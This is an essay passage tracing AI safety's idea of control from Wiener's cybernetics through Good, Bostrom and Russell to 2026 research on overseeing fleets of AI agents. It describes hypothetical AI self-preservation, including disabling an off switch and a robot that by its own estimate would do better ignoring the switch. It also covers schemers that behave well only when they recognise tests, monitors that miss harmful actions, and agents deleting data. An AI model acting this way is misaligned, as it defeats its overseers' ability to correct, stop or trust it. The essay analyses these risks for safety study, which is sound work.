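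The machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan argued in 2018 that McCarthy's name for the field had won, but that Wiener's mixture of statistics, control theory and pattern recognition had come to dominate it. *On AI vs/as cybernetics* reproduces the passage.

At least part of the attitude that Pickering admires did not carry over with the methods. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward, shows one difference. In 1972 Harry Klopf, a scientist working for the Air Force, argued that nerve cells act to maximize something, rather than to stay within limits as homeostats do. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton set out to test Klopf's idea at the University of Massachusetts and became the founders of modern reinforcement learning.

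Battle's wheeled homeostat stopped changing its connections once it had enough light. A program rewarded for light would keep looking for more unless its programmer capped the reward. Programmers now usually set such programs to seek the highest score instead.

Mutual adjustment is also rarer than the methods might suggest. Engineers correct a language model billions of times during training without being able to say in detail how it works, which is close to what Beer recommended for exceedingly complex systems. But once they release it, they usually hold its weights fixed. The model responds to what each user types, and users learn which wordings get the answers they want, but they can't change the weights. In that respect, users are like the other units of the homeostat when Ashby locked one unit.

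### Morozov and the stone

In *The AI We Deserve*, an essay in *Boston Review*, Evgeny Morozov (2024) blames cybernetics for the narrowness of AI. He asks what computer scientists might have built without the influence of the Cold War. He argues that the founders of AI equated intelligence with reaching a goal. This suited the armies, companies and government offices that funded them, which he calls the Efficiency Lobby, but he thinks the deeper source was cybernetics, with its guided missiles and thermostats. In his view, cyberneticians at least remembered that these devices were models of a living brain, whereas AI researchers defined intelligence as whatever a computer could reproduce.

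Morozov's alternative comes from Hans Otto Storm, a radio engineer and novelist who died in 1941. Storm imagined a Stone Age man strolling through a field of stones with no particular plan. He notices one that might make a spearhead, and only then decides to make a spear. If the shaping goes wrong, he can use the stone for something else. Morozov calls this kind of thinking ecological reason, because the goal arises from a person's encounter with his surroundings.

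The description of cybernetics fits Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, who defined purpose by the goal a machine pursued, but it fits Pask much less well. Terry Winograd, a Stanford computer scientist who replied to Morozov's essay, offers Musicolour as an alternative from the beginning of the field. But he doubts that playful machines are what people need, and thinks Morozov has left out care, without which being playful doesn't make a machine any better.

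Morozov answers that he wants a "non-AI project", not more machines like Pask's. The project would use some of the same technology to develop people's own imagination and moral reasoning. So although the essay is about a missing alternative to AI, it gives little support to the view that British cybernetics was that alternative.

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders object to the emphasis on origins. In *Trust Issues* (2024), they compare AI with the internet, which began as a military project and changed completely once companies took it over. They think the trouble lies in who owns the models, not in solving problems.

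Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, claims that people did adopt the cybernetic approach, and that it led to personal computers, the internet and the Japanese factories where workers helped to improve production. Morozov replies that those factories were still hierarchies working for higher output. He isn't impressed by feedback and some participation if managers alone set the goal, and on this he is surely right.

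The Cold War explains less than Morozov suggests. Walter and Ashby worked in Britain, where there was far less military money for computing, and cybernetics declined there anyway. McCarthy says that European AI researchers got by for years on what little the established sciences left over. Without the Cold War, both fields might have stayed small.

Morozov describes one group that turned the money down. Some eccentrics with ties to MIT set up the Environmental Ecology Lab in the late 1960s. The lab took its inspiration from Storm and refused to work with the military or big companies. *What if AI sought not to simulate or automate humans* quotes an earlier essay by Morozov in which the lab's leading figures, Warren Brodey and Avery Johnson, ask whether computers had to be "mere slaves". The lab achieved little. Nicholas Negroponte, a young architecture professor who knew its founders, accepted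 corporate and Pentagon money and founded the MIT Media Lab, where, by Morozov's account, the playfulness gradually became a selling point for gadgets.

### What would count as evidence

Pickering excused the failure of Beer's pond by arguing that no approach can succeed on the spare time of a few enthusiasts. The history of neural networks supports him, since it shows that a sound method can lose its funding. Funders largely gave up on neural networks around 1970, and for years they looked like a dead end. When researchers finally had enough data and computing power, the networks outperformed the symbolic programs that had replaced them.

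That history gives much less reason to think the cybernetic approach would have been safer or kinder. A large part of the cybernetic programme was eventually funded, and a few very large companies now decide what the resulting systems are for. Better evidence would have to come from machines that differ in the way Pickering cares about, where people and machines adjust to each other.

Robots allow a rough comparison. Shakey, which ARPA paid the Stanford Research Institute to build in the late 1960s, modelled its surroundings and planned each move. It could take a long time to cross a specially prepared room. Brooks's robots moved around busy offices without stopping to plan. But they benefited from twenty years of improvements in electronics, and unlike them, Shakey could take a typed instruction to push a particular block and work out how to reach it.

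A fairer trial would give two teams the same money and the same job, such as moving medicines around a hospital. One team would build a machine that plans from a model. The other would build one that adjusts by trial and lets nurses and porters change its aims as they work. After six months, the organisers would alter the building in a way neither team expected, then count late deliveries, injuries, and the mistakes each machine made before it recovered. They would also check whether a porter could make each machine stop or serve a different ward first. The journalist Brian Merchant, in his reply to Morozov, says that democratic technology must include "access to a kill switch", which this check would test directly. Supporters of the 2026 proposals for a cybernetics of AI agents could run a similar trial in software.

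The adjusting machine might well cause more injuries. Walter could enjoy his tortoises' unscripted behaviour because they weighed only a few pounds and could do no worse than bump into a visitor, but hospital staff would want to know what a machine was going to try next.

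## Where AI safety got its idea of control

Hospital staff would want to know what a robot was about to try because they might need to stop it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that even if people could in principle understand everything a machine did, they could fail to stop it in time because it might finish its task before they understood what it was doing. The article began as a lecture in Chicago in December 1959.

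AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, now call something close to this the control problem, and some of them quote Wiener. But the word "control" has changed meaning several times between 1960 and the policies of today's AI companies.

### Nine million bottles

Wiener's article contains an argument about command and another about steering. In the first, he compares machines with slaves. A slaveholder wants a slave who is obedient and clever enough to help, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Wiener thought that clever Greek slaves in Rome must often have run their owners' affairs. His point here was that slavery contradicts itself, though he granted that it is bad because it is cruel.

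The second argument starts from the claim that "human action is a feedback action". Patients with locomotor ataxia may have good muscles, but they cannot stand up because they don't get signals from their muscles and tendons about their position. Someone with an off switch has the same problem if he gets no information about when to press it. In Wiener's example, a programmer sets a bottle factory to produce as much as possible, and the owner could go bankrupt before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

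Suppose the factory makes 50,000 bottles a day and the orders stop. If the owner sees the sales figures after a week, he has 350,000 bottles he can't sell, and if he sees them after six months, he has about nine million. If the machinery ran ten times as fast, he would have to find out ten times sooner to limit the loss to the same number of bottles. This is why Wiener wanted people's understanding of their machines to develop as quickly as the machines' performance.

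Wiener concluded that if people cannot intervene in time, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they really want and not "a colorful imitation of it". He worried most about machines that learned to fight nuclear wars by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game didn't match what a country wanted, the machine might win the game and still destroy the country. Wiener had held this view for at least ten years. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* describes an essay he drafted for the *New York Times* in 1949, predicting that machines would do what people asked for, not what they should have asked for.

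This idea of control involves little mutual adjustment between person and machine. Wiener described the two as very different agencies working for a common purpose, but the purpose was always the person's, and the machine's part was to receive it accurately.

### Samuel's reply

Wiener's best evidence was IBM's checkers program, written by Arthur Samuel. A simple game-playing program gives fixed weights to factors like the number of pieces and their freedom to move, and chooses the move with the highest total. A learning program also periodically reviews past games and works out which weights would have fitted the winning ones better. After 10 to 20 hours of play, the checkers machines could beat the people who had programmed them, and Wiener said that they had escaped their makers' "completely effective control".

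Samuel replied in *Science* that September. As quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He held that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions derived from these". Two years later, in *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Samuel called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

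Samuel was right that his program had no will, but Wiener's argument doesn't require one, since the bottle factory does exactly what its owner asked. Samuel's subsidiary intentions are also less reassuring than he supposed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine told to fetch the coffee. It can't do that if it is switched off, so a sufficiently intelligent machine would have a reason to disable its off switch. That intention follows from the instruction to fetch the coffee, even though nobody put it into the machine. Researchers now call such aims instrumental goals, and much of the worry about advanced AI is based on them.

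Samuel's criticism of Wiener's forecasts was stronger. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) complained of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and judged the fears largely unjustified. He also pointed out that in 1952 Wiener had made the opposite mistake of expecting computers to remain too limited to process information well. But Wiener's later fears were about machines far more capable than any that existed in 1981, so the good record of early computers was weak evidence against those fears.

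Wiener did not think disaster was inevitable. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he agreed that machines might get the upper hand but called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness".

### Good's docile machine

I. J. Good, the statistician who had broken codes with Turing, considered a machine that could outdo any human at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

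"Docile" belongs to the language of command, but here the machine itself has to supply the method of control. People can trust its advice only if it is already docile, and in that case they hardly need the advice. Even so, Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

Good belonged to the Ratio Club, so he had certainly heard Ashby and Walter talk about cybernetics over dinner. That gave him the chance to borrow an idea, but it doesn't show that he did. According to the members list in Husbands and Holland, he worked under Turing at Bletchley Park, the wartime code-breaking centre, years before the club existed, and his name isn't in the letter in which Bates first proposed members. He can't have taken the idea of an intelligence explosion from Wiener's article, because according to the timeline in Muehlhauser (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*,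 Good described it in 1959, before the article appeared.

Turing is a more likely influence. In 1951 he told an audience in Manchester that people should at some stage expect machines to take control, and on the radio he considered "turning off the power at strategic moments". He referred to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which a country bans machinery for fear that people will become the inferior race. Wiener also discussed Butler's prediction in 1960, so some of the similarity between Turing and Wiener may come from Butler.

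The idea is easier to trace after 1965, because later writers quoted Good. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge quoted him in *Technological Singularity*, including the condition about docility. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, begins its case with Good's argument. They worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first organisations to study these risks.

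Wiener seems to have had less direct influence on this group. Someone on LessWrong, a forum where many of the early debates about AI risk took place, posted extracts under the title *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* and was "struck by the strong overlap" with the forum's own themes. A reader who had learned those themes from Wiener would not have been surprised, so the post suggests that the ideas were similar but not that the forum got them from him, though one post can't show where a whole community got its ideas.

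### A principal and an agent

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made "the control problem" a standard term with *Superintelligence* (2014), which Brundage (2015) found clearer and more rigorous than earlier work on the subject. Bostrom took his framework from economics, where a principal-agent problem arises when someone, such as an employer, relies on an agent whose interests may differ from their own and whose work they can't fully observe. He saw two such problems in building a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people in nearly every field. The project's funders have to control the developers, and the developers have to control the machine. He called only the second "the control problem", and divided the possible solutions into limiting what the machine can do and shaping its goals.

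This is command by someone who doubts the loyalty of his subordinates, and disloyal subordinates can make feedback less reliable. In Wiener's factory the sales figures are accurate but arrive too late, so a faster report would have saved the owner. Bostrom's principal needs a way to check the report that doesn't depend on the agent, because the figures may arrive on time and later turn out to have been invented by the agent.

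### A helmsman who has to guess the port

*Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019) quotes Wiener's warning about the purpose put into the machine, so in this case the inheritance from Wiener is beyond doubt. In the preface, Russell defines the problem of control as "retaining absolute power over machines that are more powerful than us". This is as plain a statement of command as anything in the domination reading, but the design he recommends is much less like command.

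Russell thinks AI researchers made a mistake when they defined an intelligent machine as one whose actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. In this approach, which he calls the standard model, people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. He finds the same approach in economics, statistics and control theory, where engineers design a system to minimise some measure of error. But people can rarely state everything they want. King Midas, for example, asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then couldn't eat because his food turned to gold too.

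Wiener wrote that people must be sure of the purpose if they can't intervene "because the action is so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data". Russell's quotation replaces these words with dots. This is reasonable in a short quotation, but it removes the part about feedback. Readers of *Human Compatible* might miss that Wiener's article puts at least as much weight on speed as on stating the goal correctly. A slightly wrong goal matters less if the owner can see what is happening and stop the machinery.

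Russell's essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* proposes a design that reintroduces feedback. Its three principles are that the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, that it starts out uncertain what they are, and that it learns about them from what people do. Russell argues that such a machine would accept correction and allow people to switch it off.

The reason is expected value. Suppose a household robot is about to throw out a pile of old newspapers. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that the owner wants them gone, in which case throwing them out would gain her 10 points, and a 40 per cent chance that she doesn't, in which case it would lose her 10.

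- If it just throws them out, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- If it waits and lets her stop it, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she will prevent the mistake.

A robot that was certain of a person's wishes would gain nothing by waiting for her to decide. Uncertainty about those wishes therefore gives the robot a reason to leave the off switch alone.

The result is weaker if people make mistakes. Suppose the owner gives the wrong answer one time in ten. Waiting is then worth 5 points, still more than the 2 points for acting. But if the robot has watched her for a year and is 95 per cent sure that she wants the newspapers gone, acting is worth 9 points and waiting only 8.5. By its own estimate, it would serve her better by ignoring the switch. A machine built this way may defer less as it learns more, and the owner would have to hope that its confidence was justified.

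Russell calls this arrangement an assistance game and describes it as a "two-way process", since people may change their behaviour to teach the machine what they want. The game is closer to steering than to Pask's conversation, despite the similar description. The machine is like a helmsman who hasn't been told the port and has to work it out from the owner's reactions. In the basic version, the person's preferences stay fixed while the machine's estimate of them improves. The owners of the fishing boat had no fixed preferences for a machine to discover, because they made up their minds during the day.

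Russell lists changing preferences among the unsolved problems, and worries that a machine might change people to make them easier to satisfy. His example is the software that chooses what people see on social media. If its objective is clicks, it can get more of them by making users more predictable than by learning what they like. Pask would have expected a good conversation to change both parties. Neither man supplied a way to distinguish a change of mind that a person would welcome from one that merely suits the software, which anyone building Pask's kind of machine today would need.

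### What companies and governments fear losing

Official definitions of loss of control are mostly about constraining the machine. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) surveys them, then offers its own definition based on setting and achieving goals. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, refers to AI systems operating outside human control. Other definitions refer to human oversight failing to constrain a system, or to systems actively undermining that oversight.

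The companies' safety policies are more specific about the warning signs. Meta's policy covers failures in the company's ability to understand and oversee its systems, and it lists model abilities such as noticing a test or a monitor and behaving differently in response. Google DeepMind's covers models that could undermine human control. Elon Musk's xAI measures tendencies such as deception and sycophancy, while the South Korean company NAVER reviews a model's capabilities whenever its performance improves greatly. Meta's concern with understanding is close to Wiener's demand that understanding keep pace with performance, though this doesn't prove that the company had him in mind.

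"Human control" can describe very different arrangements. If a company can stop its model at any moment, humans control the model, but the company's customers and the rest of the public may have no say. Chin and colleagues similarly observe that one group can control a situation over which another has lost control. Bostrom's first problem, between the people who pay for a machine and those who build it, also leaves out everyone else. Burroughs's lifeboat is still a useful test here, because the two murderers could truthfully say that the boat was under human control.

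### Is control over others good?

The philosopher Sven Nyholm (2022) doubts that more control is always better. He distinguishes direct from indirect control, and robust control from control that fails when circumstances change. He argues that self-control is usually good, but control over others may not be, and slavery is the obvious case. Vacek (2023) replied that people should want considerable but not unlimited control over AI systems.

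Both Wiener and Nyholm compare controlling machines with owning slaves, but Wiener warned that the arrangement wouldn't work, while Nyholm worries that it might work and still be wrong. Whether it would be wrong depends on whether the machine has interests that people could harm. Russell assumes it has none, and says this is the main difference between his robot and an employee. If he is right, switching the robot off wrongs nobody. If he is mistaken, his design has the moral problem Nyholm describes. It also loses part of its protection against Bostrom's disloyal agent, since the robot would have interests of its own to pursue.

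Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe a loss of control in which no machine needs to disobey. Chin and colleagues summarize the paper as arguing that the economy, culture and the state could each drift away from what people want as AI takes over more of the work, leaving people unable "to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". A government that gets most of its money by taxing wages has a reason to keep workers healthy and fairly content, and workers can put pressure on it by going on strike. If most of the money came from firms that employ almost nobody, the government could ignore a strike. Elections might continue as before, but voters would have lost one way of correcting the government's course.

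This is a failure of steering. An off switch can't solve it, because each AI system in the example may be doing exactly what its owner asked. A character in *Erewhon* already warns that bondage to machines "will steal upon us noiselessly and by imperceptible approaches", and Wiener's article contains a version of the same fear. He thought trouble arises whenever two controllers work at very different speeds, whichever is faster. A machine may be too quick for the people operating it, and people have a similar problem with history and science, which move so slowly that any one person sees only a small part of the process and can't tell where it is going.

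Lee (2021) objects that people never controlled their societies and so have no control to lose. That is true if control means command, but if it means steering, people have had more of it at some times than at others, and they can lose some. The remedies that Kulveit and colleagues propose, such as measuring how much influence people have lost and limiting how much AI systems acquire, make sense only if control means steering. These remedies are harder to carry out than a test of a single model, because nobody agrees on how to measure a population's influence over its own future.

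### Schemers and complex systems

Much safety work treats a model as a possible schemer, meaning one that pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues (2026), whom Chin and colleagues cite, list seven indicators of a loss of control. Three of them (scheming, manipulation and deception) describe an opponent, like Wiener's devil that cheats. Two more (self-preservation and acquiring resources without permission) could come from an opponent or from a machine with no hostile intent, such as Russell's coffee machine. The last two (goals that carry over wrongly to new situations and behaviour that drifts over time) could occur in any complicated system, and they resemble Wiener's other devil, which is merely hard to understand.

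The choice between them affects what a test can show. If a model is merely complex, and the tests resemble its real work, passing them is good evidence that it rarely fails. A model that failed in 0.3 per cent of cases would have about a 95 per cent chance of failing at least once in 1,000 tests, so a perfect score suggests a lower failure rate.

Suppose the developers think there is a 10 per cent chance that the model is a schemer, which behaves well whenever it recognises a test and badly whenever it doesn't. If a schemer would recognise every test, it would get a perfect score, as a safe model would, so the developers learn nothing from the score and their estimate stays at 10 per cent. If it would recognise 99.9 per cent of tests, it has a 37 per cent chance of passing all 1,000, and a perfect score lowers their estimate to about 4 per cent. If it would recognise only 99 per cent, a perfect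 score practically rules out that the model is a schemer. Fear of a schemer is therefore a reason to make tests hard to recognise rather than to give up testing. It also explains why Meta treats a model's awareness of tests as a warning sign.

Treating a model as a complex system leads to an approach closer to Beer's advice to act, watch the result and adjust. This works only if people survive the first mistakes. Russell points out that superintelligent systems with a global impact would allow "no simulators and no do-overs". The adaptive approach therefore suits an assistant that books meetings much better than one that runs a power grid, even if neither is inclined to scheme.

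Developers who expect deception also have to discount a model's explanations of its own reasons, much as Wiener had to do without the enemy pilot's account of where he was going. If the model is complex but not deceptive, they lose useful information. Its explanations may well be wrong, but the errors aren't meant to mislead, so the developers could compare the explanations with what the model does and learn when to believe them.

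## Requisite variety applied to the oversight of AI

People need time to compare a model's explanations with its behaviour. Companies now run large numbers of AI agents, programs that work with little supervision on tasks such as answering customers or editing code. In 2026 several groups of researchers went back to Ashby's law of requisite variety to work out how much oversight these agents need.

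### Control without command

Chin and colleagues start from what people want to get done. They define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but wouldn't come about anyway, as a sunrise would, and to reach them reliably.

They think control requires four things. People must be able to set goals and change them, like a tourist who gets stuck in traffic on the way to the airport and books a later flight. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. A bus company that measures demand only through its app has a faulty loop, because it may cut routes that older passengers use. They need requisite variety, which a company lacks if it can deal with any one complaint but not with a thousand on the same day. Finally, the goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole. If a delivery firm pays drivers a bonus for scanning each barcode at the right address,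 a driver may scan the parcels and then keep them.

People can therefore lose control without any AI system gaining it. For example, AI has made fake evidence easy to produce, but checking it still takes a lot of work. If enough fake evidence reaches the courts, judges can no longer reliably find out what happened, and they lose control of their main task.

People can also keep control without commanding everything. A shepherd with a dog moves the flock without directing each sheep, and the delivery firm delivers its parcels without telling drivers how to steer. Chin and colleagues conclude that people might keep control of what they care about even if they can't directly control an AI system.

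This is steering toward a goal that somebody still has to choose. Chin and colleagues remark that, from the managers' point of view, a drivers' union is a possible source of misalignment because it gives the drivers more freedom to act. The drivers might describe the same union as a way to gain some control. The definition applies equally well to both groups, so a company that is "in control" of its agents may still have customers who control nothing.

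Chin and colleagues use "variety" more broadly than Ashby did. They count a heater that is too weak for a blizzard as lacking variety. But a heater with a hundred settings between barely warm and lukewarm has plenty of variety in Ashby's sense and would still leave the room cold because it lacks power. The broader meaning makes a better checklist, but Ashby's proof doesn't cover it. The paper is conceptual and doesn't test the checklist.

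### What became of Ashby's assumptions

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, apply the law to agents inside companies. They assign control theory to the single agent, the study of complex adaptive systems to groups of agents, cybernetics to the people who supervise them, and engineering practice to the whole fleet. Their first version of the law uses entropy, where A is what the agents do and O is what the overseers do:

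H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O)

This inequality can't serve as a test, because it is true of any two variables. The right-hand side is the information that A and O share, which can never be more than the information in O. A reviewer who approves everything without looking would pass, because her responses have no entropy and reveal nothing about the agents, so both sides are zero.

Their second version can fail:

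human variety × G ≥ agent variety

G is the gain in how much one person can handle with the help of summaries, automatic sorting and AI assistants. Telukunta and colleagues want companies to treat any shortfall as a reason not to deploy. They also suggest that auditors ask for the figures when checking compliance with the European Union's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems.

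This version omits Ashby's allowance for cases where many disturbances lead to the same outcome. That allowance is very large for a reviewer with a stop button, because pressing it prevents whatever the agent was about to do. Two responses, approve and stop, are therefore enough for any number of possible actions, provided she knows which ones to stop. The hard part is working that out in the time she has. Ashby covered this too, when he compared a regulator to a channel of communication.

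Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, reverse the roles by treating the agent as the regulator and its environment as the source of disturbances. They argue that an agent can do its task robustly only if its possible outputs and its internal states each have at least as much variety as the environment. This leaves out the same allowance, since an agent that sorts a million different emails into three folders needs only three outputs. They come close to correcting this when they advise designers to have an agent work with a compressed picture that contains only what matters for the task.

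The two papers give conflicting advice about tools. Wang and colleagues recommend giving an agent a wider range of actions so that it can cope with more situations. Telukunta and colleagues count every extra tool as more behaviour for the overseers to handle. Wang and colleagues are right about what the agent needs, and Telukunta and colleagues are right about what its overseers face, so a company that gives an agent more tools will also have to expand its oversight.

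Wang and colleagues also change Ashby's idea of ultrastability. In the homeostat, the second loop rearranged the connections but left the limits where Ashby had set them. In their account, the slow outer loop can revise the limits too. If a coding agent keeps failing to meet a requirement, the outer loop either reformulates the goal or refers the problem to a person. The requirement is sometimes wrong, but reporting that a goal can't be met is very different from choosing another goal, and the design permits both.

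Wang and colleagues support their principles by analysing coding, computer use and automated research, not by experiment. For evidence, Telukunta and colleagues classified 62 public incidents involving AI agents, along with 22 software tools for managing agents and 35 company deployments. Two of their five predictions failed. They had expected human oversight to be the weakest part of most deployments, but found that companies were weakest at managing how agents affect one another. They found no public evidence of such management in any of the 35 deployments.

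These results are evidence about what companies disclose, but they don't test the inequality. Telukunta and colleagues did not measure the variety of any agent or reviewer, and they admit that the entropy of an agent's behaviour is hard to estimate in practice. Researchers could test the inequality by recording how much work reviewers at several companies face and checking whether missed errors rise sharply where it predicts.

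*The Biomimetic Architecture of Software 4.0* (Sheldrake and Scheffler, 2026) goes further and argues from Ashby's law that controls placed around an AI system can never regulate it as well as controls built into it. The law doesn't imply this. For example, a garden fence keeps a dog off the road even though it is outside the dog and contains no information about it.

### One reviewer and fifty agents

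Suppose a company has 50 AI agents that each take 40 actions a day, and ten of the 2,000 daily actions are harmful. One reviewer can study 100 actions a day before they take effect, and she recognises every harmful one she reads.

If she picks actions at random, she reads 5 per cent of them and stops, on average, one harmful action every two days. The other nine or ten a day go ahead. Sampling works better against a fault that repeats. If one defective agent takes all ten harmful actions each day, she has a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one on the first day and a 92 per cent chance within five days, and can then switch that agent off.

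The company could also restrict the agents. Suppose 1,600 of the actions are reading and drafting, and all ten harmful ones are among the 400 that send messages, make payments or delete files. If she ignores the reading and drafting, she can check a quarter of the rest and stop two or three harmful actions a day. If the company then limits the agents to 100 of these riskier actions a day, she can check them all and stop every harmful one. People must then do the other 300 themselves each day or leave them undone.

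Or the company could add an AI monitor that reads all 2,000 actions. If it flags 90 per cent of the harmful ones and 4 per cent of the harmless ones, the reviewer receives about 89 actions, nine of them harmful. She has time to check them all, so only one harmful action a day gets through.

The company then doubles the number of agents. The monitor now flags about 177 actions a day, and she can still read only 100. If the rest go ahead unread, about ten harmful actions a day get through instead of one. If they wait for her, the queue grows by 77 a day. Telukunta and colleagues call this the zero-touch deployment paradox: the easier agents are to launch, the sooner there are too many for people to oversee. Agents also affect each other, and going from 50 agents to 100 raises the number of pairs from 1,225 to 4,950.

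The example also shows why a large gain is not enough. With 50 agents, the reviewer needs a gain of 20 to cover 2,000 actions, and the monitor provides about 22, so by this count the company meets the inequality. But a program that picked 89 actions at random would provide the same gain, and the reviewer would again stop about one harmful action every two days. An auditor who checks the gain would also have to check how many harmful actions the monitor misses.

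That number is hard to know. Suppose the monitor fails to recognise any of the ten harmful actions, perhaps because the company built it and the agents on the same model. The reviewer then receives about 80 alarms a day, all false, and her records look the same as they would if the agents were harmless. If she spends her remaining 20 readings on actions the monitor did not flag, she will find the first harmful one after about ten working days on average. Telukunta and colleagues recommend using different underlying models for critical work, so that the models are less likely to fail together.

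Monitoring may also get harder. *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 interviews with experts to examine how AI systems may become harder to audit before release, monitor in use and investigate after an incident. If that happens, companies will have to rely more on measures that don't depend on watching a model, such as limits on what its agents are allowed to do.

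### Resilience and irreversible failure

Someone who favours the adaptive approach might say that the company should make sure it can recover from the harmful actions it misses, instead of trying to stop every one. The same argument could apply to a whole society. Even if AI improves quickly, organisations take time to change how they work, so its effects might arrive slowly enough for courts, schools and regulators to adjust.

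Chin and colleagues also treat failure as normal, since people miss trains and governments lose elections all the time. They want systems that can take some damage and recover. The *Titanic* could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, but the iceberg opened five. With enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, most passengers would probably still have reached New York.

Resilience also depends on having parts that don't all fail at once. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies supplied 88 per cent of the language-model services that businesses used through programming interfaces in late 2025, so one fault could affect many firms at once. They suggest borrowing from the rules for very large banks, which require a bank to hold more capital the more the financial system depends on it. Regulators keep the highest category empty to deter any bank from growing into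 it.

The serious objection is that trial and error requires making errors, and a system can't learn from a fatal one. Suppose a system searches at random, like the homeostat, and one setting in ten works. On average it will try nine bad settings before it finds a good one. If one failure in twenty is fatal, the chance of a fatal failure before it finds a good setting is about 31 per cent.

Some AI agent failures are of this kind on a small scale. Wang and colleagues point out that a single typed command can erase data without a confirmation prompt, and that an agent may click "Confirm Delete" as readily as "Next". A recoverable failure can also provoke an unrecoverable response. In an example from Chin and colleagues, a government finds that its AI border monitoring has become unreliable and sends troops to replace it, and the neighbouring country thinks they are preparing to attack.

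Defenders of the adaptive approach can reply that companies don't have to risk everything on each trial. Telukunta and colleagues recommend releasing a change to a small group first and automatically restoring the old version if it goes badly. They would also give agents more freedom only while errors stay within a budget, which is ten a day for a target of 99.5 per cent and 2,000 daily actions. Chin and colleagues propose treating AI systems like employees, whom a company can promote step by step and demote when they do worse than whoever had the job before. If such precautions reduce the share of failures that are fatal from one in twenty to one in 500, the random searcher's chance of dying before it succeeds falls from 31 per cent to about 2 per cent.

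This is a good reply when faults show up early and on a small scale. It is weaker against faults that appear only when thousands of agents interact, and against a schemer that behaves well until the company trusts it with more. An error budget can also mislead, because a simple count gives a misfiled invoice the same weight as a deleted database. Telukunta and colleagues deal with this by requiring a person's approval for the most consequential actions. Requiring approval is command, and it seems right for actions that nobody can undo.

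Going back also requires people who can still do the work. The payments company Klarna used an AI assistant for two-thirds of its customer service chats and reduced its staff, then had to start hiring again after service got worse. People's skills can also fade. In an experiment that Chin and colleagues describe, people worked on fraction problems with an AI assistant until the researchers took it away without warning. Those people then solved 57 per cent of the problems, compared with 73 per cent for people who had never had the assistant. A company that wants to be able to switch off its agents has to keep some staff in practice, which uses up part of the money it hoped to save.
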